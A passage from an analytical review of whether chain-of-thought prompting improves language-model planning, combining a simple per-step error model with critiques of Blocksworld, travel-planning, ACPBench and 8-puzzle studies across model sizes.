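The first action is different because a model that answers directly has to choose it after a fixed number of layers. A poor first move adds only a few extra actions in Blocksworld but can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, so the theoretical case for a chain that looks ahead is much stronger in Sokoban.

### A simple error model

A model that knows the right method can still make mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. For ten steps, this gives 0.35 at *p* = 0.90, 0.90 at *p* = 0.99 and 0.99 at *p* = 0.999. For 100 steps, *p* = 0.99 gives only 0.37. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find that the success rate falls to *s*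 at about $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$ steps. The success rate therefore drops below 50% at 69 steps for a model that is right 99% of the time per step, and at 693 steps for one that is right 99.9% of the time.

To see what this implies for chain-of-thought prompting, suppose that writing out the steps halves the error rate at each action. The factor of two is invented, and the table is only an illustration:

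| Error rate per step, direct → with steps | Success on 10-step plans | Gain in points | Success on 100-step plans | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 30% | 0% → 3% | 3 | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| 20% → 10% | 11% → 35% | 24 | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| 2% → 1% | 82% → 90% | 9 | 13% → 37% | 23 |
| 0.2% → 0.1% | 98% → 99% | 1 | 82% → 90% | 9 |

The prompt halves the errors of all four models, but the gain in valid plans ranges from 0 to 24 percentage points because it depends on each model's success rate. When error rates are small, a model with success rate $x$ with written steps has a success rate of about $x^2$ without them, so the gain is about $x - x^2$. The gain is largest at $x = 0.5$, when the prompt takes a model from 25% to 50%.

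The largest gains should therefore come on problems of middling difficulty for a given model. The same problems may show no gain in a weak model, whose written steps are too unreliable, or in a strong model that already solves them directly. Comparing a small model and a frontier model on one fixed problem set cannot separate this effect from a real difference in how well they use written steps. A fairer test adjusts the difficulty for each model until it solves about a quarter of the problems directly. If small models still gain less, the error model that assumes an equal benefit for all models is wrong.

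*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern in four puzzles, including Blocksworld. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning brought little or no benefit on the easiest versions, a clear benefit on harder ones, and none on the hardest, where both kinds of model scored zero. This supports the expectation only indirectly, because the experiment tested built-in reasoning rather than prompting. Plan length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. As *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out, the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, needs exponentially many moves, but each move is easy to choose.

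The error model also implies that writing out the steps can't hurt, since it assumes that writing always reduces errors. In practice, every written step is another chance to make a mistake. When Kurtulush asked for reasoning on 164 programming tasks, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 74% to 46%, while Qwen2.5 32B's rose from 62% to 85%.

### When errors are not independent

Errors can make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns. Most models were nearly perfect at the first step but still failed in long runs. The researchers then planted mistakes in the conversation history, and the more they planted, the less accurate the later steps became. Larger models were no more resistant to this, but models with thinking switched on were. For a model without built-in reasoning, $p^n$ with *p* taken from the first step therefore overestimates the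 chance of getting all *n* steps right.

Errors can also cluster in certain problems, which makes the success rate higher than the formula predicts. If a model gets every step right on half of the problems and 80% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 90%. The formula then predicts 35% success on ten-step plans, but the true rate is 55%. GPT-5.5's results on *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long software workflows, show a similar gap. The model passed 94.9% of the individual subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from lenient grading, because the benchmark does not recheck every intermediate result in a chain.

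The predictions depend most on whether the model can repair its errors. Suppose that at each step a model's correct record of the state becomes wrong with probability 0.01, and a wrong record becomes right again with probability *c*. After 100 steps the record is correct 37% of the time if *c* is 0, 57% if *c* is 0.01, and 91% if *c* is 0.1. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) prove more generally that with error rate $\epsilon$ and a recovery chance of at most *c*, the long-run failure rate is at least $\epsilon/(c+\epsilon)$. They also prove that the error rate rises if irrelevant text keeps accumulating in the model's input, which counts against very long chains.

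A chain of thought lets a model detect an impossible action while reasoning and leave it out of the final plan. A model that answers directly cannot take back an action once it has written it.

It is less clear whether models do notice their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running AI agents, reports that models that get no outside feedback do not reliably improve their answers by reviewing them, and sometimes make them worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and corrected 16.7% of its errors. The strongest model's few errors were probably on the hardest questions, so these percentages do not show that weaker models are better at checking their work.

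## Experiments that vary the prompt

Researchers can measure how much a chain-of-thought prompt lowers a model's error rate by giving the model the same problems several times and changing only the prompt. The main studies of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. Their success rates are out of date, since newer models solve many of the same problems outright. The comparisons are still useful because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in early 2024, had no thinking mode that could obscure the effect of asking for steps.

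### State tracking on small problems

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 0. The first prompt contained only the rules and the problem, the second added a solved example, and the third, the state-tracking prompt, annotated that example. They also ran all three prompts on an obfuscated version of the problems with misleading names.

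| Prompt | Blocksworld, valid plans out of 600 | Obfuscated version, valid plans out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 (35.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| One solved example | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) |
| One example with state tracking | 214 (35.7%) | 54 (9.0%) |

With state tracking, GPT-4 solved eight more of the ordinary problems than with the plain example and four more than with no example. These differences are well within chance, since two equally good prompts would often differ by 2 or 3 percentage points on 600 problems. Writing the problems in PDDL instead of English had a much larger effect, with GPT-4 solving only 106 without an example and 75 with one.

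Many of the plans may have left out an action that the goal requires, a fault that notes about the state do not address. The group checked GPT-4's plans again under very lenient rules, by which every action is always possible and nothing ever becomes false. A plan can then fail only if it omits a required action, such as stacking A on B, and about 39% of the plans still failed.

On the obfuscated problems, GPT-4 produced 26 valid plans with the plain example and 54 with chain-of-thought prompting. Valmeekam and colleagues write that this improvement was not significant, but a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand comparisons. When "attack" stands for picking up a block, GPT-4 cannot guess from the name what the action does, so an example that spells out each effect probably carries more information than it does in ordinary Blocksworld. Even with chain-of-thought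 prompting, more than 90% of the plans were invalid.

### Towers of up to 20 blocks

Stechly and colleagues tested the common claim that the worked examples in chain-of-thought prompts teach the model a procedure. If so, the model should apply the procedure to larger problems than those in the examples. They wrote 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower of 3 to 20 blocks. The model only has to find the bottom block and stack the others in order. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, so the plans have 4 to 38 actions. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in the study.

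The experiments test each prompt on the same 261 problems. The prompts are those described earlier, from the bare instruction to the stacking prompt that covers only this class of problem, plus two that give solved examples without reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo is a later and cheaper version of GPT-4.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
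| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Plain examples from all of Blocksworld | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| State tracking | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| General recipe (all blocks on the table first) | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Plain examples of towers only | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Narrow stacking prompt | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the problems without help, far below the 35% it reached in 2023, presumably because the 2023 problems had at most five blocks. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, it solved three more of the 261 problems, and the other two models did not noticeably improve.

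State tracking again made no difference to the GPT models, and it lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by almost 12 points compared with plain examples. Reply length may be part of the reason. A 20-block tower takes 38 actions, so a reply in this format needs 77 descriptions of about 30 facts each, or more than 2,000 facts. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could write only about 4,000 tokens in one reply, so their replies for the taller towers were probably cut off. Reply length can't explain the 2023 result, because those problems were small.

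Stechly and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts help only when the examples closely resemble the problem, and that the models match patterns instead of learning a procedure. As evidence, they note that only the narrowest prompt came close to 59%. Their own table doesn't support this conclusion. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with the general prompt, which works for any Blocksworld problem. Compared with plain examples of the same kind, the general prompt added 45 percentage points for GPT-4, 23 for GPT-4 Turbo and 21 for Claude 3 Opus, while the narrowest prompt added 51, 23 and 9. Averaged over the three models, both prompts score about 42%.

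The paper has no error bars, which the researchers say would have been too expensive. By a rough calculation, GPT-4's 8-point advantage with the narrow prompt could be due to chance. Claude 3 Opus's 13-point advantage with the general recipe is much harder to attribute to chance, and it is in the opposite direction to what the researchers' account predicts.

The length of the example plans might explain the result. In the prompts that the paper prints, the general prompt's examples build towers of three and four blocks in plans of 6 and 12 actions, while the narrow prompt's examples build towers of two and three blocks in plans of 2 and 4 actions. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of generality from the effect of length.

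The researchers' view still has some merit, because building a tower from blocks on the table is the easiest kind of problem for the general recipe. The first half of the recipe takes existing towers apart, and here there are none. When the researchers tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for, which for the general recipe is all of Blocksworld, they found no meaningful improvement except on the narrowest classes of problems. The results in the table therefore show that a model can pick out the relevant half of a longer method, but not that it can carry out the whole method.

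The researchers also argue that the gains fade soon after the towers grow taller than those in the examples. Accuracy did fall sharply with height, whichever prompt the models had, but GPT-4's average of 59% is hard to reconcile with that claim. If the 261 problems are spread evenly over the 18 heights, a model that solved every tower of up to 12 blocks and none above would score 56%. GPT-4 must then have solved many towers several times taller than any in its prompt.

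A fall in accuracy as towers get taller also doesn't prove that a model lacks the method. Under the simple error model, a model that knew exactly what to do but got 2.6% of its actions wrong would solve 90% of three-block towers and 37% of 20-block towers, and average about 60%. Only a much steeper fall would be evidence that the model hasn't learned the procedure.

Self-consistency, the vote among five replies, did not help with the tall towers. With the narrow prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, and Claude 3 Opus stayed about level at 26.4%. Most votes ended in a random pick, so GPT-4 Turbo's drop may simply come from sampling the replies at a temperature of 0.7.

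### Coins, letters and sums

Stechly and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo on longer versions of three tasks that earlier work had used to demonstrate chain-of-thought prompting. In the coin task, up to 28 people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. In the letter task, the model joins the last letters of up to 20 words. The arithmetic task has expressions with up to 29 operations on one-digit numbers, built so that every intermediate result is also a single digit.

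| Task | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Last letters | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Last vowels | 5.8% | – | 27.0% |
| First letter of word 1, second letter of word 2, and so on | 1.8% | – | 26.0% |
| Arithmetic | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| Arithmetic, with a reminder that all results are single digits | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

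These gains are much larger than in Blocksworld, and the bare instruction produces most of them. The coin result fits Li and colleagues' theorem about even and odd counts, because the coin is still heads up only if the number of flips is even. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, it did little better than guessing.

The content of the examples hardly mattered on coin flips and last letters, where examples with mistakes gave 96.8% and 48.2%, almost as good as correct ones. GPT-4 Turbo evidently already had a method for both tasks, and the examples mainly prompted it to write down the steps. In Blocksworld, by contrast, the bare instruction had no effect, while a detailed procedure more than doubled the success rate of all three models. A planning prompt seems to need to supply a method that the model does not produce by itself.

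Long problems were difficult in these tasks too. On coin flips, GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes on up to four flips, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31. On letters and arithmetic, the advantage of chain of thought over direct answers disappeared as the problems grew. In the letter task, the long answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. In one transcript, the words were "Analy Daniel" and the correct answer was "aa", the first letter of the first word and the second letter of the second. The model found both letters but kept following the pattern of the worked examples instead of stopping. It took the third letter of "Analy" and the fourth of "Daniel", and answered "aaaiye".

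In the arithmetic task, Stechly and colleagues tested five models, from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-4 Turbo, on all 118 ways to combine two one-digit numbers into a one-digit result. Every model got all of them right, yet chain-of-thought prompting still failed on long expressions. The researchers take this to mean that the failures do not come from accumulating errors, and that the models never learned the algorithm from the examples.

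The 118 tests are not enough to support that inference because they cover only the arithmetic in each step of the worked examples. The model also has to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression with the result in the right place. If it made a copying error on just 2% of steps, it would fail 44% of the 29-step problems even with perfect arithmetic.

### Other domains, trips and calendars

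Writing prompts by hand for domains other than Blocksworld is laborious, so Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*, had a language model translate PDDL files into English. They used the translations to compare prompts on 13 domains. Their chain-of-thought prompt was less restrictive than the state-tracking format and had the model write "thoughts" between its actions, for instance about what the plan still needed.

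English prompts often beat PDDL prompts, especially because they allow written reasoning. Asking for only a plan did much worse than the strongest methods. ReAct, in which the model reasons and then chooses one action at a time, stood out. It outperformed exhaustive breadth-first search in 7 domains and an optimal planner in 6, but a classical planner that accepts any valid plan did better in every domain. ReAct also doesn't require the model to commit to a whole plan at once, so its advantage may not come entirely from the written reasoning.

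Everyday planning tasks depend less on a strict sequence of actions and more on meeting many conditions at once. *TravelPlanner* (2024) requires a complete itinerary of three, five or seven days, with transport, meals, sights and lodging. A plan passes only if it stays within the budget, meets the traveller's other wishes and follows eight common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. In the version that tests planning alone, the prompt contains all the necessary travel information.

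GPT-3.5 Turbo passed six of the 1,000 test problems (0.6%) with a direct prompt and four (0.4%) with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. With chain-of-thought prompting, the share of individual common-sense rules that its plans obeyed rose from 59.5% to 64.4%, but the share of plans that obeyed all of them fell from 2.7% to 2.3%.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with the newer GPT-4o mini on the benchmark's 180 validation problems. The model's pass rate was 2.8% with a direct prompt and 2.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of one plan. It rose to 15% with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo, which used the benchmark's checking code as the critic.

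Neither experiment can show whether chain-of-thought prompting helps with travel planning, because the simple error model predicts almost no visible gain at pass rates this close to zero. GPT-4 Turbo would have been a better model to test, since it passed 4.4% of the test problems with a direct prompt, but the benchmark's prompt comparison used only GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The other well-known benchmark of this kind, NATURAL PLAN, has three tasks: ordering a trip through several cities, meeting as many friends as possible in a day, and finding a free slot in several calendars. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gave five solved examples without reasoning in all its standard prompts, and did not compare direct with chain-of-thought prompting. On trips, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.8%, GPT-4 31.1% and GPT-4o 3.7%, and no model got above 5% once a trip had ten cities. *End-to-end PDDL Planning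 with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have since saturated the benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues did test reasoning written after the answer, by showing each model its own trip plan and asking it to find and fix any errors. Every model did worse, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined more than the weaker GPT-3.5. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to counting day 5 both as a day in Helsinki and as the day of the flight out, although the benchmark's correct itineraries count travel days this way. Its revised plan reached Helsinki on the last day of the trip instead of spending five days there. Without an outside checker, the models could replace correct plans with wrong ones, and the stronger models had more correct plans to begin with.

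### Many solved examples instead of a few explained ones

A prompt can also show a method by giving many solved problems without explanation. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7% of the trip problems after one example and 39.9% after 800, which took up to 355,000 tokens. GPT-4 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 examples and got worse with more.

In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Bohnet, Nova and colleagues varied the number of examples in prompts for PDDL domains, and presented their results as a counterweight to those of Stechly's group. (Sel and colleagues also replied to the sceptics, with the search-style AoT+ prompt.) On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% with one example and 48% with 40, and more examples did not help. GPT-4 Turbo started near zero and peaked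 at 43% with 200 examples. On Mini-Grid, in which a robot has to find its way through rooms with keys, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 examples.

For generalisation, the important test is whether examples of one size help with problems of another. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rates:

| Examples in the prompt | Problems with 3–7 blocks | Problems with 8–9 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 3–7 blocks | 40.0% | 25.6% |
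| 70, with 3–7 blocks | 46.3% | 36.3% |
| One, with 8–9 blocks | 39.0% | 20.3% |
| 70, with 8–9 blocks | 38.3% | 18.4% |

Seventy small examples in the prompt raised the success rate on larger problems by almost 11 points. They worked twice as well as 70 examples as large as the test problems, so the model was not simply copying plans of matching length. Bohnet and colleagues call this good generalisation, which is accurate within the range they tested.

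But the result contradicts Stechly and colleagues less than it might seem. The examples contained no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test chain-of-thought prompting. The larger problems also had only one or two more blocks than the largest examples, while Stechly and colleagues went from examples of two to four blocks up to towers of 20 blocks.

Bohnet and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy over a similar increase in problem size. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 S, a smaller model, on solved Blocksworld problems instead of putting examples in the prompt. After training on problems with three to seven blocks, it solved 96.3% of new problems of that size and 34.2% of problems with 8 to 20 blocks. Training on the larger problems raised the second figure to 67.0%.

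Generalisation was worse in Logistics. After training on problems with one or two packages, the fine-tuned model solved 99.8% of new problems of that size but only 10.8% of problems with three to five packages. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because the model solved 63.4% of the larger problems when it was trained on problems of that size. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given 30 small problems as examples in the prompt, solved 56.4% of the small problems and 11.3% of the larger ones. The size of the examples probably didn't cause its drop, because with 30 larger examples it solved only 8.0% of the larger problems.

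Bohnet and colleagues also found that small changes in wording matter. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results improved when they replaced "My plan is as follows" with a request for the plan as plain text without formatting. On the five-block problems from Valmeekam and colleagues' set, the model solved 14.2% with one English example, 23.6% with one PDDL example and 30.9% with two PDDL examples. GPT-4, by contrast, did much better in English than in PDDL in 2023. Prompts with a single example were the most sensitive to small changes. A difference of around ten points between two prompts can therefore come from their format, and a study that tries only one wording of each cannot rule this out.

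They also ran the only test in this group that adds written reasoning to a small open-weight model. On the NATURAL PLAN trip and calendar tasks, they had Gemma 2 27B consider several solutions before answering, using one of three methods: Tree of Thoughts; Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and spends more effort on those that have done well so far; or a debate among several copies of the model about their answers. With few examples in the prompt, each method made Gemma competitive with GPT-4 and the Gemini 1.5 models answering directly. On trips, the larger models outperformed Gemma once the prompt contained more than four examples.

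The debate method, which has no explicit search, did about as well as the tree search. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that on such tasks, writing out reasoning and weighing more than one solution may matter more than which procedure is used. But all three methods call the model many times, while the larger models had to answer in a single call. Gemma's gains therefore combine the effects of written reasoning and extra attempts.

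## The same prompts given to large and small models

Testing whether small models gain less from written reasoning requires models of several sizes, one set of problems, and two prompts that differ only in the reasoning. Bohnet and colleagues' test of Gemma 2 27B does not settle this, because the small model reasoned and the large models did not. Only a few planning studies come closer, and most of them lack either a prompt without reasoning or a task that requires whole plans.

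### Robot instructions in 2022

Wei and colleagues had the cleanest design. They gave models from 350 million to 540 billion parameters the same worked examples. For the baseline, they used the same kind of examples without the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, only the larger models improved. They concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps at around 100 billion parameters and hurts performance in most models below 10 billion.

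Their experiments also included a planning task, SayCan, in which a model turns a request to a robot into a list of actions from a fixed set. The prompt contained six worked examples, and the test had 120 requests. These are the success rates for a selection of the models:

| Model | Parameters | Word problems, direct → chain of thought | Robot plans, direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
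| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% → 0.5% | 12.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% → 0.5% | 20.8% → 9.2% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% → 2.4% | 17.5% → 35.0% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% → 4.1% | 34.2% → 40.0% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% → 4.4% | 20.0% → 41.7% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% → 29.9% | 65.8% → 70.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% → 46.9% | 81.7% → 87.5% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% → 56.9% | 80.8% → 91.7% |

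The robot-planning results do not fit the 100-billion-parameter rule. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, and the 6.7-billion version of GPT-3 gained the most. Their gains and the losses of the two smallest models are too large to be chance, even with only 120 requests. The gains of 4 to 6 points in the rest of the column could be chance.

Part of the reason is that the biggest models had little room to improve. PaLM 540B already handled 97 of the 120 requests with the direct prompt, and chain-of-thought prompting cut its failures from 23 to 10. UL2's failures fell from 96 to 70. UL2 gained more in percentage points, but PaLM's failures fell by a much larger share, so which model benefited more depends on the measure.

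The gain also depended on who wrote the reasoning. Three of the researchers separately wrote chains of thought for the same examples, and PaLM 540B scored 91.7%, 88.3% and 85.0% with them, compared with 80.8% without any reasoning. When the reasoning came after the plan, the model scored 83.3%.

The planning in SayCan is easy. In the plan for fetching an energy bar, for instance, no action interferes with another, and most of the difficulty is in working out what the person wants. The SayCan result is therefore weak evidence about Blocksworld, where a model can understand the goal and still fail by stacking A on B too early.

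The same paper includes a more mechanical task that is relevant to planning recipes. The examples showed how to join the last letters of two words, and the test used four words. PaLM 8B got 0.2% right, PaLM 62B 13.4% and PaLM 540B 63.0%. The small models also often repeated themselves or never gave an answer that the grading program could read.

The size threshold did not hold in later tests. Qwen2.5 7B gained 68 points on grade-school arithmetic in Kurtulush's tests, although it has fewer parameters than the PaLM model that gained nothing in 2022. Wei and colleagues had warned that larger models also tend to get more training, so parameter count was probably a proxy for training.

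### Worked searches, from 8 to 405 billion parameters

In January 2025, Sel and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of model sizes on standard planning problems. They tested nine models with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the search-style AoT prompt, and AoT+, which restates the blocks' positions every few actions. Meta's published Llama 3.1 models come in three known sizes. Google has not disclosed the sizes of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, but Pro is the stronger model.

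| Model | Blocksworld: chain of thought | AoT | AoT+ | Logistics: chain of thought | AoT | AoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 17% | 52% | 7% | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25% | 35% | 77% | 5% | 32% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 8% | 8% | 27% | 6% | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 23% | 39% | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 25% | 46% | 16% | 24% | 57% |
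| GPT-4o | 34% | 43% | 73% | 16% | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 45% | 82% | 14% | 24% | 80% |
| Claude | 43% | 66% | 82% | 27% | 41% | 53% |

The Llama results come close to the matched test that the simple error model requires. In Blocksworld, the 8B model started at 4% and the 70B model at 6%. With AoT+, the 8B model rose to 5% and the 70B model to 52%.

In this experiment, the 8B model gained less from AoT+ than the 405B model did, and its low starting point does not explain the difference. Under the simple error model, the 405B model's rise from 25% to 77% means it made about a fifth as many errors per step. If AoT+ had reduced the 8B model's errors by the same factor, the 8B model would have solved more than half of the problems.

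Sel and colleagues describe planning as an ability that emerges with scale, and the Llama results seem to fit that description. The Gemini results fit it less well. With the same prompt, Gemini Flash-8B went from 8% to 27% in Blocksworld, a gain of 19 points, while the Llama model of the same size (8 billion parameters) gained 1 point. How a model is trained therefore matters a good deal too.

The 8B Llama model could benefit from a long prompt. AoT+ raised its score from 4% to 28% on a task in which the model guesses the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. On Logistics it gained 12 points. By the same calculation, that means its errors per step fell by roughly half, while the 405B model's fell to about a tenth of what they were.

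Restating the situation seems to be the part the small model couldn't use. Sel and colleagues also tested a version with restated situations and human-written searches. In Blocksworld, it took Llama 70B from 17% with AoT to 52%, Llama 405B from 35% to 80%, and the 8B model from 3% to 6%. A written record of the blocks helps only if it is right, and an 8B model may get it wrong too often to benefit. Sel and colleagues checked the accuracy of the restated situations for the 70B model only, so this explanation is a guess.

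#### What the baseline leaves open

The table compares kinds of written reasoning but doesn't include a direct prompt, so it can't show how much any of them adds to asking for the plan alone.

GPT-4's chain-of-thought results may be close to what direct prompting would give. Its replies in Blocksworld were too short to hold much reasoning, and its 35% score matches what Valmeekam and colleagues got from the same model without any worked example. If so, AoT+ improved on direct prompting by nearly 50 points. The paper gives token counts only for GPT-4, so this inference doesn't extend to the other eight models.

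Some of the baselines also look too low. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4% in Blocksworld, while the weaker Flash scored 16%. Bohnet and colleagues got 35% from Pro with a single example, on problems with three to seven blocks. Pro's baseline could be this low because the prompt didn't suit the model or because the program that reads its replies misread them. Either problem would also exaggerate the gain from AoT+, whose examples all end with the plan in PDDL.

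Prompts also carry over badly from one model to another. With GPT-4, LLM-Modulo, which uses an outside checker, matched AoT+ at 82%. With Claude, it scored 19%, less than half of Claude's chain-of-thought score. Sel and colleagues suggest that its developers had tuned it for GPT-4. Giving every model the same prompt can therefore favor the model the prompt was developed on.

Extra attempts did not close the gap between sizes either. Tree-Planner samples 25 plans, merges them into a tree and backs out of failed branches. With this method, Llama 8B solved 7% of the Blocksworld problems, the 70B model 16% and the 405B model 33%. When the models criticised and rewrote their own plans for up to ten rounds, they solved 3%, 8% and 25%, almost the same as with chain-of-thought prompting.

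#### Examples with random wrong turns

In Sel and colleagues' tests, searches assembled from random steps did about as well as human-written ones. The random searches scored 70% on the Game of 24 and 54% on crosswords, compared with 71% and 52% for the human-written ones. Voting among ten ordinary chain-of-thought replies solved 9% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

In Blocksworld, Llama models of all three sizes did about as well with random searches as with human-written ones, scoring 4%, 16% and 35% with random searches and 3%, 17% and 35% with human-written ones. The larger models evidently did not learn from the hints in the examples about which step looks promising, and the smallest model did no worse without them. Plausibly, a model learns from the examples that it may try things and go back, but must already have the skill to do so. This fits Stechly and colleagues' finding that examples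 with mistakes worked almost as well as correct ones on coin flips.

### Questions about plans

*ACPBench* covers more small open-weight models than any of the studies above, but it tests them with questions about plans rather than having them write plans. The questions span 13 domains and seven tasks, such as determining whether an action is currently possible, what follows from it, whether a given sequence of actions is a valid plan, and whether a plan contains an unnecessary action. Each task has a yes/no version, where guessing scores 50%, and a four-option version, where guessing scores 25%.

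The researchers gave 22 models a chain-of-thought prompt with two worked examples, and also a direct prompt with none. Averaging over the seven tasks gives these scores:

| Model | Four options, direct → chain of thought | Yes/no, direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-code 8B | 19% → 29% | 49% → 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% → 44% | 57% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 41% | 52% → 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 48% → 51% | 58% → 66% |
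| Llama 3 70B | 71% → 74% | 69% → 79% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% → 77% | 83% → 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% → 57% | 65% → 78% |
| GPT-4o | 74% → 75% | 67% → 82% |

On questions with four options, the 8B models gained the most and the largest models gained almost nothing, the reverse of the pattern in 2022. On yes/no questions, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B gained 10 to 15 points, while the 8B models gained at most 5. In these results, whether small models benefit more than large ones depends on the question format.

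Some of the small models' gains have little to do with reasoning. Random guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25%. Granite-code 8B, an IBM model for programming, scored below that with the direct prompt, probably because some of its answers were unreadable. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score to about the level of guessing.

The chain-of-thought prompt includes both examples and reasoning, while the direct prompt has neither. *ACPBench* tested these effects separately on the four-option questions in five of the domains, using Granite 8B and Llama 3 70B. For both models, two examples with reasoning beat the direct prompt, but two examples without reasoning did best. The examples therefore seem to account for the gain on these questions, and writing out the reasoning reduced it.

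The average covers large differences between tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting helped models of most sizes on four-option questions about whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan, which require following the state through every step. GPT-4o rose from 38% to 54%, Llama 3.1 405B from 50% to 63% and Llama 3 8B from 37% to 49%. But when the question was which of four actions could ever become possible, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 53% and GPT-4o mini from 56% to 22%. Answering that question can require ruling out every route to an action, so some replies may have reached the 1,024-token limit before finishing.

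A model's age mattered more than its size. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Llama 2 70B (2023) scored 30% on the four-option questions, while Llama 3 8B (2024) scored 44% with about a ninth of the parameters. Comparing an old large model with a new small one therefore does not isolate the effect of size.

A model can also be good at answering questions about plans but bad at making them. When the researchers trained Granite-code 8B on questions from eight of the domains, its score on new four-option questions from those domains rose from about 20% to 94%, and adding examples or reasoning to the prompt didn't raise it further. But the trained model solved only 44 of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, up from 24 before training.

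#### Models that reason anyway

*ACPBench* includes two models with built-in reasoning, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from 2024. Such models already do most of what a chain-of-thought prompt asks for, so one would expect it to have a small effect. With a chain-of-thought prompt containing two examples, o1-preview's score went from 88% to 87% on the four-option questions and from 87% to 90% on the yes/no questions. o1-mini's scores fell from 81% to 75% and from 84% to 82%, respectively.

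The worked examples are short and show one way to reason through a question. A model trained to find its own way may do worse by imitating them, but the drop for o1-mini comes from a single run of each prompt, so it is weak evidence. The safer conclusion is that the prompt did not help either model on questions of this kind. This may not hold for writing whole plans, and the one study that gave such models several prompts on a real search problem found a different pattern.

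### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The longest puzzles need 31 moves. Like Blocksworld, the puzzle has no dead ends, but it has no solving method as simple as Blocksworld's, which starts by putting every block on the table.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 random tile puzzles without code execution. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro were frontier models at the time, GPT-5-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-5-Thinking, and Llama 3.1 8B is the only small open-weight model of the four. Each model had one attempt per puzzle with each of three prompts. The zero-shot prompt asked for only the list of moves. The chain-of-thought prompt added three solved examples that show the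 board after every move. The search-style prompt used the same three example puzzles and scored each possible move by how far it would leave the tiles from their places.

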